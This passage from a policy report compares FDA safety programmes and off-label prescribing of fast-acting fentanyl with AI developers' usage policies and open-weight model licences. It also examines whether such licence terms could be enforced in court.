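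The two sets of figures also come from different measurements. Fleischman and colleagues looked at first prescriptions under Medicare and used a generous test of tolerance. They averaged each patient's opioid doses over five periods, from the previous 7 days to the previous 90, and counted the patient as tolerant if any one average was high enough. The manufacturers' analysis counted patients in health plan data, and its test required a prescription for at least seven continuous days at a sufficient dose, immediately before the TIRF prescription. A patient with a short gap between prescriptions could pass the first test and fail the second. The manufacturers' method would therefore find more violations even among the same patients.

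The 51% figure may be too high for this reason, and the FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method. Claims data can also miss opioids that patients paid for themselves. But even under the generous test, 30% of first prescriptions before the programme went to patients without known tolerance, so the strict definition doesn't fully explain the problem. The programme probably reduced a common and dangerous practice without coming close to ending it. We can't tell from either study how many overdoses this prevented. Rollman and colleagues obtained some data on harm, but one set was heavily redacted and the others relied on voluntary reports.

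### The repair of 2020

The FDA approved new rules in December 2020. According to the FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines*, doctors must now document a patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and the pharmacy must check for changes in tolerance each time it dispenses the drug. Outpatients must also enrol in a registry, which the FDA uses, with other data, to watch for harm. The FDA admitted in the letter ordering the changes that existing data had not been enough to monitor adverse events in these patients.

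Adding a check on the condition that mattered most for safety took nine years. The rules took full effect on 29 March 2021, and FDA's *Changes to the TIRF REMS Implemented on March 29, 2021* mentions stakeholders' concerns about the transition.

The revised programme requires proof that patients are opioid-tolerant, but it relies mostly on monitoring to check that the medicines are prescribed for cancer pain. The programme's original goals included prescribing and dispensing TIRF medicines "only to appropriate patients", meaning opioid-tolerant patients with cancer pain. The new goals dropped this phrase, and the HHS Office of Inspector General worried that doctors might take the change as approval for treating other kinds of pain. The FDA did agree to use the registry to watch for off-label prescribing.

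### Has anyone paid a penalty?

Manufacturers have sometimes faced consequences. In 2017 the US government reached settlements with Novo Nordisk and Aegerion over their conduct under the REMS programmes for, respectively, the diabetes medicine Victoza and the cholesterol medicine Juxtapid. Federal prosecutors charged Insys executives with racketeering in 2016, and the company's founder in 2017, but that case was about how Insys sold its fentanyl spray, and prosecutors could have brought the same charge without any REMS.

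These cases show that the government can act when a company's conduct is bad enough, but they don't make up for the lack of routine enforcement, such as a fine for a late assessment or the removal of a doctor who repeatedly ignores the rules. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the FDA had limited authority to make manufacturers comply with their programmes, and recommended that the FDA ask Congress for more. The FDA said it would consider this.

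### Does signing a form help?

Many programmes require patients to sign a statement that they understand the risks. Researchers in the United States recently ran a randomised trial of one of these forms, from the programme for mifepristone. Mifepristone taken with a second medicine, misoprostol, is the most common abortion regimen in the country, according to *The US Food and Drug Administration's Regulation of Mifepristone* (2026).

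The form had been in dispute for a decade. In 2016 the manufacturer, Danco, asked the FDA to drop it. As *FDA preemption of conflicting state drug regulation* recounts, the agency's review team agreed, because the form repeated what patients already learned from the Medication Guide and ordinary counselling. The FDA Commissioner overruled the team, reasoning that the form would not interfere with access and would give more assurance that patients understood the procedure and its risks.

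The trial tested whether the form added to patients' knowledge. It ran at five clinics from January to October 2025, and a copy of its registry entry at Syfrah (2026) lists an enrolment of 637. All patients first received standard counselling and the Medication Guide. The researchers then randomly assigned them to take a 12-question test before or after reading and signing the form. The questions covered the form's contents, such as side effects and when to seek medical care.

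RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* reports that the two groups were equally knowledgeable, which supports the FDA reviewers of 2016. The patients took the test on the day of their visit, when they should have remembered the form best, so a later test would probably not have shown a larger benefit. The trial measured knowledge, not safety, and did not examine other parts of the programme, such as prescriber certification. A form might also be more useful in clinics with poor counselling.

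### The costs

A rule can discourage doctors even if it does little for safety. *Spatial Disparities in Mifepristone Use for Early Miscarriage and Induced Abortion* reports a 2021 survey of 53 obstetrician-gynaecologists in Massachusetts. When naming the biggest barrier to using mifepristone for miscarriages, 23% chose uncertainty about how to comply with the REMS, the most common answer. None chose the signed form. The sample is small, and the share varied from 4% to 64% between regions, so the exact figure means little. But the survey suggests doctors may avoid a medicine because the rules seem complicated, even if no single requirement is very hard to meet.

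The FDA has sometimes decided that the burden is too great. In March 2020, it announced that it would temporarily stop enforcing certain REMS requirements so that people could keep their distance from one another at the start of the coronavirus pandemic (FDLI, *A Look Back at Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, 2020). In 2025, it removed the programme for clozapine, an antipsychotic that can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. That programme grew out of "No Blood, No Drug", one of the oldest and strictest schemes, which allowed patients the medicine only if they had blood tests.

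Restrictions can also raise prices by keeping samples from companies that want to make generic versions. These companies can normally buy samples through ordinary suppliers, but when a REMS restricts distribution, the brand-name manufacturer can refuse to sell. In 2017, no law specifically required manufacturers to provide samples. The Congressional Research Service reports that manufacturers cited safety and the risk of being liable if a generic company mishandled the medicine as reasons for refusing.

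Manufacturers could also delay competitors by dragging out negotiations over a shared safety programme, though some said the negotiations were simply complicated. Thirty-seven states sued Reckitt, the maker of the addiction treatment Suboxone, in 2016, alleging that it had failed to take part in a shared programme required by law, according to AJMC's *Study Criticizes FDA Safety Oversight of Rapid-Release Fentanyl*.

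A 2014 study estimated that such tactics cost $5.4 billion a year, about a third of it borne by the federal government. The generic drug industry's trade association sponsored the study, so the figure may be too high. But the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had also raised concerns about the practice. In 2016, members of Congress introduced the CREATES Act to stop brand-name companies from using REMS to keep generics off the market. The version that became law was meant to expand generic companies' access to samples.

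### What separates stronger programmes from weaker ones

The programmes differ most in what has to happen before a patient can get the medicine:

| Programme | What doctors or patients must do | What the pharmacy must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Long-acting opioids | Doctors are offered voluntary training | Nothing about the training |
| TIRF medicines, from 2012 | Doctors pass a test and enrol; patients sign an agreement | That everyone is enrolled |
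| TIRF medicines, from 2021 | Doctors also document tolerance with every outpatient prescription | That tolerance is documented and hasn't changed |
| Isotretinoin, for patients who can become pregnant | Patients take a pregnancy test for each month's supply | That the system has authorised the prescription |

The last two are stronger because the pharmacist needs recent evidence about the particular patient. A doctor who disagrees with the rule can pass a knowledge test and then ignore what it taught, but would have to falsify a record to get around a requirement for a patient's test result. This kind of check works only for conditions that leave a record, such as tolerance, pregnancy and, in principle, cancer. But the TIRF programme never made the pharmacy confirm a cancer diagnosis, and most of the Medicare prescriptions went to people without one.

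Somebody also has to look for violations in data that the people under suspicion don't control. The TIRF manufacturers found none through their own reporting channels, but existing insurance claims showed the problem almost as soon as the FDA asked for them.

Finally, it matters who monitors a programme. A REMS leaves monitoring to the manufacturers, despite their conflict of interest. The FDA can correct for this if it demands good data and acts on them quickly, but with fast-acting fentanyl it spent years asking for better data before it changed the rules.

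## Why is off-label use allowed, and how common is it?

An American doctor can usually prescribe fast-acting fentanyl for back pain without breaking the law, even though the drug isn't approved for that use. The FDA decides which uses a company may sell a medicine for, but it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, which includes choosing a treatment for a particular patient. States license doctors and can discipline them, and patients can sue for malpractice, but prescribing off-label isn't misconduct in itself.

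### What the FDA controls

To sell a medicine, a company must show that the drug is safe and effective for the use the company proposes. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains that the FDA normally expects at least two convincing clinical trials, though it can be flexible. The label lists the approved use. To add another use, the company has to apply again with new data.

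The law does not expressly forbid companies to promote medicines for unapproved uses. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Second Circuit Rules That Certain Off Label Use Speech Is Protected* (2021), the FDA infers a ban from the rules against misbranded drugs. A medicine needs approval for each use its seller intends, and promoting it for an unapproved use is evidence that the seller intends that use. A company that promotes a medicine this way and ships it may therefore be shipping an illegal product, even though the same pills are legal when sold for the approved use.

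A company doesn't incur this liability merely by knowing that doctors prescribe its medicine off-label. In 2021 the FDA amended its rules to make clear that such knowledge alone doesn't mean the company intends the unapproved use. A company can therefore earn a large income from off-label prescriptions as long as it doesn't encourage them.

Doctors' freedom has a few exceptions. Federal law makes it a crime to distribute human growth hormone for uses the government hasn't authorised, and the rules on controlled substances also limit prescribing. Congress can forbid a particular use of a medicine, but it has seldom done so.

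### Can the government stop a company from talking?

One objection to the ban on promotion is that manufacturers should be allowed to tell doctors about any use for which doctors may lawfully prescribe a medicine. Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, raised this objection after a jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug. In meetings recorded in 2005, he had promoted Xyrem, a narcolepsy medicine, to doctors for unapproved uses. According to Midpage's *United States v. Caronia* (2012), Xyrem already had a prominent safety warning and a centralised distribution system, but controlling distribution evidently didn't stop its seller from promoting it for other uses.

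In December 2012 a federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction by two votes to one. It held that the government cannot prosecute manufacturers or their representatives "for speech promoting the lawful, off-label use" of an approved drug (quoted in Brownlee, Taylor and Gould, 2012, *Second Circuit Vacates Misbranding Conviction for Pharmaceutical Representative on First Amendment Grounds*). The court found that the ban did not directly advance the government's interest in public health, and that the government could have used means that restricted speech less (National Law Review, *Federal Court Vacates Conviction for Truthful Off-Label Promotion of FDA-Approved Drug*).

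The decision didn't end prosecutions. It covers only approved drugs whose off-label use is legal, and it doesn't bind courts in other regions. In 2023 another federal appeals court upheld the convictions of two former executives of Acclarent, a medical device company, over a device that the government said they had sold for an unapproved use. According to Justia's *United States v. Facteau* (2023), the court held that prosecutors may use promotional speech as evidence of a device's intended use. Tyler, in *U.S. v. Facteau*, traces this to a Supreme Court case that allowed speech as proof of motive or intent. The distinction between the two rulings is subtle, because prosecutors could treat the same sales pitch either as the offence or as evidence of one.

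The FDA does tolerate some company communications about unapproved uses. Its *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) lets companies send doctors journal articles, clinical guidelines and textbook material about these uses, and add presentations of their own. The studies must be scientifically sound. The company should state that the FDA hasn't approved the use, describe serious risks, mention any REMS for the medicine, disclose payments to authors, and identify any sound studies that reached the opposite conclusion. It should also keep this material apart from its ordinary advertising, on a separate web page and in a separate part of its conference booth.

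If a company follows these recommendations, the FDA doesn't intend to treat the communication alone as proof of a new intended use. The guidance isn't binding, and in March 2026 the FDA still listed it as not for current implementation while another government office reviewed its disclosure provisions. In June 2026 the FDA proposed a similar approach for communications with insurers and other payors about unapproved uses, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Revised Payor Communications Draft Guidance* (2026).

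### How common is off-label use?

The most familiar estimate for the United States is that about one prescription in five is off-label. It comes from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, which David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford published in 2006. They used a 2001 survey in which doctors reported their prescriptions and the diagnosis for each, and compared the diagnoses with the labels of 160 common medicines. They classed 21% of the prescribing as off-label, and found little or no scientific support for 73% of that off-label prescribing.

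Later studies produced roughly similar figures, though they counted different things. In a 2012 study of family doctors in Quebec, Tewodros Eguale and colleagues found that 11% of prescriptions were off-label. Their data came from an electronic system that required doctors to record the reason for each prescription, which is probably more reliable than inferring the reason from a diagnosis. In a 2019 study of American children, Divya Hoon and colleagues counted visits instead of prescriptions and found that doctors ordered at least one medicine off-label at 18.5% of visits between 2006 and 2015. Companies have often not tested their medicines in children, so a doctor who treats a child may have little choice but to prescribe off-label.

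Off-label rates differ greatly between medicines, so these averages are a poor guide to how well people obey any particular label. In Radley's study, 83% of the use of gabapentin, an epilepsy medicine, was off-label.

### Does it harm patients?

Eguale and colleagues used the Quebec records again in 2016 to compare the side effects of off-label and approved use. They followed 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009, and counted the adverse events that doctors recorded when they stopped or changed a medicine. The rate was 19.7 events per 10,000 months of treatment for off-label use and 12.5 for approved use. After they adjusted for differences among patients and medicines, the rate was 44% higher for off-label use.

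The excess was mostly in off-label uses without strong evidence, where the adjusted rate was 54% higher. For off-label uses with strong evidence, it was only 10% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was observational, so some of the difference may reflect sicker patients or more watchful doctors, and it didn't measure benefits. But the results suggest that the strength of the evidence matters more than whether the FDA or its Canadian counterpart has approved the use.

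The main argument for allowing off-label use is that labels can lag behind the evidence. A label changes only after a company has gathered data and applied to change it, but a good trial may persuade doctors years earlier. For an old medicine with cheap generic versions, the company may never apply, because competitors would share the extra sales. RAPS's *Drug repurposing* reports that patients' and industry groups told the FDA there are significant opportunities to find new uses for existing drugs. A strict ban would also leave some patients with no treatment, because their disease has no approved one or they have tried every approved medicine without success. The FDA thinks off-label prescribing may be most common among these patients.

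The argument against allowing off-label use is that doctors can be confident in a treatment and still be wrong about it. The FDA gives the example of medicines for irregular heartbeats. Doctors once widely believed that suppressing minor irregularities after a heart attack would help patients survive, and published sources recommended it. When researchers tested this in a controlled trial, the medicines suppressed the irregularities, but patients who took them died at two and a half times the rate of those who didn't. An ineffective medicine can also do harm by taking the place of one that works.

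If companies could freely sell an approved medicine for any use, they would also have less reason to pay for trials of new uses. Restricting promotion is a compromise that preserves some of this incentive while leaving doctors free to prescribe. How well it works presumably depends on how well doctors judge evidence, and the 73% figure isn't encouraging.

### Fast-acting fentanyl in Europe

Fast-acting fentanyl is a useful test of what a purpose limit achieves with few measures to enforce it. European regulators approved it for much the same patients as the FDA did: people with cancer who already take other opioids. But in the countries discussed here, the limit at first depended mainly on the label and warnings, with nothing like the American enrolment system.

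*Immediate release fentanyl in general practices* (Weesie, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) examined the 2019 records of 342 Dutch practices with about 1.3 million patients. Only 1,368 patients received immediate-release fentanyl, but roughly three quarters of them got it off-label. About 65% weren't taking enough of another opioid, and 42% had no recorded cancer diagnosis. Some 14% had received no opioid in the previous year, which makes taking fentanyl especially dangerous. Diagnoses were missing for almost a third of patients, so the researchers may have missed some cancers. On the other hand, they counted any cancer as a valid reason for the prescription, even if the pain had another cause.

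In February 2018, Spain's medicines agency issued a warning that reminded doctors of the approved use. Punjabi and Ramírez (2024), in *Appropriateness of Prescribing Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl in the Emergency Room*, examined 140 randomly chosen patients from a Madrid hospital, half from 2019 and half from 2022. All had a prescription for the medicine in the emergency room. Although 78% had cancer, only 33% had both cancer and a sufficient dose of another opioid before they arrived, as the approved use requires. The share was 36% in 2019 and 30% in 2022, so there is no sign that practice improved as doctors had more time to respond to the warning. The agency had also pointed doctors to questionnaires for assessing the risk of abuse, but the researchers found no record that anyone had used one.

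The Madrid study can't show that the warning had no effect, because it has no figures from before the warning and patients in one emergency room aren't typical of the country. But Punjabi and Ramírez also cite a study from the Valencia region in which medication reviews and a warning letter reduced inappropriate prescribing only modestly and temporarily.

The best evidence on stricter measures comes from the Canary Islands. Pozuelo, Abdala-Kuri and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022*, used wholesalers' records of deliveries to pharmacies in the province of Santa Cruz de Tenerife. They compared three measures:

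| Date | Measure | What followed in the province |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Warning to respect the approved use | Consumption stayed about level until the next measure |
| April 2019 | Regional prescribing software required doctors to link new prescriptions to an approved use | A steady fall began |
| July 2021 | National health service required validation before a pharmacy dispensed a new treatment | A faster fall followed a brief plateau |

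Annual consumption in the province fell by 55% between 2018 and 2022, compared with 34% in Spain as a whole. The province's cancer death rate hardly changed, so the fall is unlikely to be due to fewer people having advanced cancer. The extra regional check may explain the larger fall, but the province's consumption also started at twice the national level, so it had more room to fall.

These figures measure how much of the medicine pharmacies received, not why patients took it. Some of the prescriptions that stopped may have been for people who met the conditions, and some patients may have switched to other opioids. The study had no comparison group and almost no data from before the warning. Consumption rose about fourfold on El Hierro, but the island has only 11,000 people, so a few patients could account for the increase. Still, the timing suggests that doctors responded much more to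 a check in the prescribing system than to a reminder.

Nobody knows how much harm the checks prevented. In *Abuse, dependence and withdrawal associated with fentanyl*, Jobski, Bantel and Hoffmann (2022) analysed 985 European reports of these three problems and found that nearly a quarter of those about fast-acting products mentioned off-label use. The true share was probably higher, since only 27% of the reports on oral forms that included information on the patient's illnesses mentioned a tumour. The reports can't give a rate of harm, because people submit them voluntarily and an unknown number of patients had problems that went unreported.

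### Limits on access and limits on purpose

Use conditions can restrict who may obtain a product, or what that person may do with it. A supplier can check whether someone meets the conditions for access before handing over the product, as pharmacies do under iPLEDGE. Checking a limit on purpose requires knowing how the product is used afterwards, which the supplier usually can't see. At the point of supply, users can only say what they intend to do, and they may lie or change their minds.

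To the extent that the Spanish measures worked, they did so by letting suppliers check what fentanyl was prescribed for. Its approved use corresponds to a diagnosis, which a doctor can record and someone else can check. Few uses of an AI model come with such evidence. A student and a poisoner might ask the same question about toxic chemicals, and neither has anything like a diagnosis to prove why they are asking. A developer can verify that a customer is a registered company or a university laboratory much more easily than what the customer will do with the answers.

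Off-label prescribing also has a safeguard that most AI use lacks, because the decision belongs to a trained professional who can examine the patient and who may lose a licence or a lawsuit if the decision was reckless. Someone who uses a chatbot for an unusual purpose normally decides alone, and a bad decision may harm a stranger.

The term "off-label" fits general-purpose AI models poorly. A medicine has an approved indication because a company tested it for a particular disease and a regulator accepted the results. A general-purpose model has no approved indication, although the EU's AI Act attaches duties to the intended purpose of some AI systems. Its developer advertises it for writing, programming, research and many other tasks. The developer's rules therefore list forbidden uses and allow the rest, whereas a medicine's label lists the approved uses.

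## What do acceptable use policies and model licences demand?

New usage policies from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took effect in November 2026. Most of their rules ban particular uses. Others allow a use only if the customer takes certain precautions, and a few restrict who can be a customer. Developers that set conditions on their open-weight models impose similar bans through their licences.

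### Uses that OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) has 15 sections of prohibitions, which apply to everyone who uses Claude, including through a cloud company or another firm's product. OpenAI's list is shorter, and many entries are just a few words long. The two lists overlap a great deal. Both companies forbid customers to develop weapons, commit fraud, break into computers or make sexual material involving children. Both also restrict the use of a model's output to train other models. OpenAI says this is because the new model could acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards. But its ban covers only models meant to replace its own, so it also protects the company's business.

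The companies differ on politics, sex and policing. OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic used to forbid using personal data to target voters, but *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new policy drops this rule. Anthropic still forbids deceiving voters. It bans all sexually explicit content, whereas OpenAI's list has no general ban on it for adults. Anthropic also forbids using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or sentence, though it can adjust its restrictions in contracts with governments. OpenAI allows law enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved.

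The newest section of Anthropic's usage policy covers deceptive campaigns. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic already banned such campaigns, but the rules were spread across several sections. The new section also covers fake reviews, and networks of websites that pose as independent sources to influence the answers of search engines and AI systems.

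Anthropic now needs less evidence before it acts against a user. As Rijo points out, its previous policy let it suspend or end access if it learned of a violation, and the new one lets it do so if it suspects one. Anthropic has also added warnings and limits on access as milder responses. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or anyone else, and users can appeal.

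### Precautions for high-stakes uses

Suppose a letting agency uses Claude to rank applications for a flat. Under Anthropic's policy, someone with the training or experience to judge the ranking must review it before the agency acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The agency must also tell the applicants that it used AI, but need not say which model. Anthropic applies the same two duties in 11 areas, including medical diagnosis, tax advice, loans, hiring and asylum decisions.

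The duties do not cover general information, so a company may let Claude explain how a treatment works without involving a doctor. They apply once Claude recommends a dose for a particular patient. Anthropic also waives human review for some decisions that are wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but a partial payment still needs review. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect the person affected, since an insurer that pays too much harms mainly itself.

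Anthropic has separate rules for hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone, such as a delivery robot or an industrial press. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce any limits on speed, force or dose, so that an error by the model can't override them. An inspector could test most of this on the machine, without reading any conversations.

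OpenAI requires human review before a customer automates high-stakes actions in 12 areas, including employment, insurance, migration and critical infrastructure. Its policy doesn't specify who should review the actions or require the customer to inform the person affected. It is stricter about tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as some legal or medical advice. These tools need "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the changes to its high-stakes rules as clarifications.

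The precautions are the rules in these policies most like the FDA's elements to assure safe use for medicines, because they allow a risky use under supervision. But an iPLEDGE pharmacist can't dispense isotretinoin until the system has the required records, whereas the letting agency only has to promise that somebody will review the ranking. Claude will produce the ranking even if nobody reviews it.

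### Limits on who may be a customer

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers to follow both the usage policy and a separate policy on supported regions, which lists the countries where the company offers its products. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the company also excludes firms that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. A subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore can't become a customer just by opening an office in Singapore. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments can force such firms to share data and help their intelligence agencies.

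OpenAI requires prior approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models. Its changelog shows that developers of ordinary applications also had to submit them for review and wait for approval until October 2022. Two weeks after dropping that requirement, OpenAI ended compulsory registration and said it would instead monitor for violations with automated and manual methods.

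### Responsible AI Licences

A developer that releases a model's weights has to put its conditions in a document distributed with them. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) were written for this purpose. They resemble open-source licences but add behavioural-use clauses, which restrict what the model may be used for. BigScience, a research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under one of these licences, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came with another.

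The prohibitions are now fairly standard. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 recurring clauses and compares their wording across licences. For example, BigScience forbids people to use its model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". The rules for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models have longer clauses on harassment, but the idea is much the same.

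The researchers also studied which clauses people choose for their own licences. Their website generates licences from the 25 clauses, ten compulsory and 15 optional. In the 14 months to May 2025, people used it to make 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. About half of the users customised the clauses. They often chose clauses against disinformation and less often those about warfare, injury or death, perhaps because it's harder to imagine a text generator causing death. People who visit such a website already want use restrictions, so the numbers don't measure how many developers want them.

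McDuff and colleagues looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAIL-type licences, among which the researchers count those of Llama and Gemma, accounted for 12.1%, and open-source licences for 61.5%. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found the RAIL share rising above 20%. If the two figures are comparable, the RAIL share has fallen even though the number of models that use these licences has grown.

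### Llama, Gemma and the Chinese models

Chae and colleagues compare the rules for five well-known families of open-weight models. All five forbid people to cause certain harms, break the law or deceive others. They differ in their additional prohibitions and in what the developer may do about a breach:

| Model | Where the rules are | Some additional prohibitions | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
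| Llama 4 (Meta) | In the licence | Failing to disclose known dangers to users | Ending the licence |
| Gemma (Google) | In a policy that forms part of the terms of use | Sexually explicit content | Restricting use |
| DeepSeek, under its own licence | In an attachment to the licence | Military use, some automated decisions | Restricting use |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | In a policy on a website, beside an Apache 2.0 licence | Some high-risk uses | Warnings, removal and other measures |
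| Stable Diffusion | In a RAIL | Some medical and legal uses | Restricting use |

Some licences also set conditions for passing the model on. Meta's Llama 4 licence, from April 2025, requires anyone who does so to supply a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". The RAIL for Stable Diffusion goes further. Anyone who distributes the model, or a modified version of it, must include the use restrictions in their own agreement with the next user. If the distributor complies, even a user who never opens the licence file accepts an agreement that contains the restrictions. Google's terms for earlier Gemma models have a similar requirement.

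Other terms depend on the size of the user's business. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. This excludes a handful of giant competitors and has little to do with safety. The test applies on the release date, so a start-up that passes 700 million users later doesn't need Meta's permission for that version. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K2 model in 2025 under a modified MIT licence that requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name.

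Some developers exclude whole regions. Meta doesn't license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the European Union or companies based there, though people and companies there may still use products that others have built with the models. The licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator from the Chinese company Tencent, excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea altogether. Because these exclusions depend on where the user is, a person can break the licence while using the model for something harmless.

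If a user breaks the Llama 4 licence, Meta may terminate it, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Under the Stable Diffusion licence, the developer reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but has no obvious way to do this when the model is on someone else's computer.

Developers also change their terms between releases, so a user can't tell which rules apply from a family name such as Gemma or DeepSeek. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, without the custom terms that covered earlier versions. DeepSeek released its V3 model with behavioural-use clauses and then its R1 model under the MIT licence. McDuff and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL to an open-source licence and back again. They attribute such switches to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

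### When a usage policy contradicts the licence

A majority of popular open-weight models have no use restrictions in their licences. Chae and colleagues sampled 500 models in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. In the same sample, 106 models (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy. Most of these had custom licences that included the restrictions, and the rest were Gemma models.

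The 21.2% doesn't include Qwen, which made up another 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the researchers left Qwen out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention the policy. Someone could download Qwen from Hugging Face and read everything on the page without learning that the policy exists. Counting Qwen would have nearly doubled the share to about 40%.

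Even a user who knows about the policy may be free to ignore it. Apache 2.0 gives everyone a broad right to use, change and share the material for any purpose. It also sets conditions for passing on a copy, such as keeping the copyright notices, and Chae and colleagues read that list as complete. On their reading, a developer who releases a model under Apache and then publishes a list of forbidden uses is trying to take back some of the rights the licence has already granted. They think the licence will often prevail. The MIT licence raises the same problem because it also grants broad rights without restricting their purpose.

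A developer could try to avoid the contradiction by getting a separate promise from users, for example by making them accept the usage policy before downloading the weights. Chae and colleagues accept that a policy can bind people who have actively agreed to it, but someone who gets the file from a friend hasn't agreed to the policy, though they may have agreed to the licence.

The researchers propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models and attaching a usage policy. The result would no longer be an open-source licence in the usual sense, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, doesn't accept licences that discriminate against particular fields of activity. Apache and MIT deliberately omit use restrictions, since supporters of open source regard the freedom to run software for any purpose as fundamental. A developer therefore has to choose between calling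 its model open source and forbidding certain uses in the licence.

### Which breaches can someone recognise from a conversation?

A host can read what goes into its model and what comes out. For some rules this is enough to recognise a breach, but most rules also depend on something that happens elsewhere:

| What would reveal a breach | Example of a rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Anthropic's ban on sexualising minors | The ban includes fiction and role-play, so the user's purpose makes no difference |
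| Many conversations together | Anthropic's ban on fake reviews | One review looks ordinary, but 300 for the same hotel under different names don't |
| Facts about the subject | Anthropic's ban on misleading medical information | Someone has to know whether the claim is true |
| Another person's permission | OpenAI's ban on using a person's likeness deceptively without consent | The picture looks the same whether or not the person agreed |
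| The user's later conduct | Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review a loan decision | The review takes place outside the service |
| The user's identity | Anthropic's limit on foreign ownership | The evidence is in company records |

The categories are not fully separate. A fictional character's age may be unclear, and a host may need to read several conversations before it understands one. Some rules also fit more than one row. Anthropic forbids users from compiling personal information about someone to harass them. The host can see a user collecting an address, a workplace and a daily routine, but a worried relative might ask for the same details a stalker would. The ban on breaking the law, which appears in some form in almost every policy and licence, could belong in any row, depending on the law involved.

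Rules that depend on permission are especially hard to apply in computer security, because an attacker and a hired tester could type identical requests. Anthropic allows users to look for weaknesses in a system only if its owner has authorised it. Users can apply to the company's Cyber Verification Program for access with adjusted safeguards. This lets Anthropic decide partly in advance whom to trust, instead of guessing the purpose of every request.

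## Would a court enforce these terms?

A court would probably enforce some of these terms against some users. No court seems to have ruled on an AI model's responsible-use clause, which bars harmful uses such as fraud or harassment, so lawyers must reason from cases about software, websites and databases. Henderson and Lemley, who make the fullest case for doubt, argue that under American law developers probably have no copyright in what they license, which leaves only a contract. The contract binds only people who agreed to it, and federal copyright law may override it even then.

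### Is there anything to license?

A copyright licence is permission to do something that copyright law would otherwise forbid, such as copying a program. If the law doesn't forbid it, nobody needs permission, and a condition on the permission can't be enforced through copyright. So it matters a great deal whether copyright covers model weights.

Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. US copyright protects only what humans create, and although engineers choose the training data and design the model, an automatic procedure sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright law also excludes systems and methods of operation. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, traces this exclusion to *Baker v. Selden*, a Supreme Court case about a book on bookkeeping. Copyright covered the book, but anyone could use the method it described.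 The essay treats weights like the method, because they make a model work and nobody reads them for what they express.

The essay also relies on *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a judge held that training on books was fair use. That seems to stretch the decision, since the case was about copying the plaintiffs' books, not about who owns the resulting weights. Chae and colleagues also doubt that copyright protects weights, but they note that no precedent has settled the question.

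The case against copyright in a model's outputs is stronger. The US Copyright Office has repeatedly said that purely AI-generated material doesn't qualify. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, adds that Anthropic's terms give users whatever rights exist in the output. A developer that has given away its rights in a text can hardly use copyright to control how the text is used. Variant has a stake in the answer because it invests in technology that would benefit from looser rules on copying models, but on this point it largely follows Henderson and Lemley.

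Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, whom Variant cites, take a broader view of authorship. They argued in 2019 that the person who programs and trains a machine is often involved enough to be the author of what it produces. They were writing about a machine's outputs, but weights are the output of a training program, so the argument might extend to them. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, whom Chae and colleagues cite, treat weights as a compressed version of the training data. Copyright would then cover the weights, but it might belong to the people who wrote the training data, which wouldn't help the developer.

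### When has a user agreed?

Without copyright, the developer has to show that the user made a contract. US courts generally ask whether the user had reasonable notice of the terms and did something that showed acceptance. Much depends on how the website presents them:

| Method | What the user sees | Usual result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | A link to the terms, with no need to accept them | No contract, unless the user knew of the terms or could hardly miss them |
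| Sign-in wrap | A notice that signing up means accepting the terms | Depends on how clear the notice is |
| Clickwrap | A box or button marked "I agree" | A contract |

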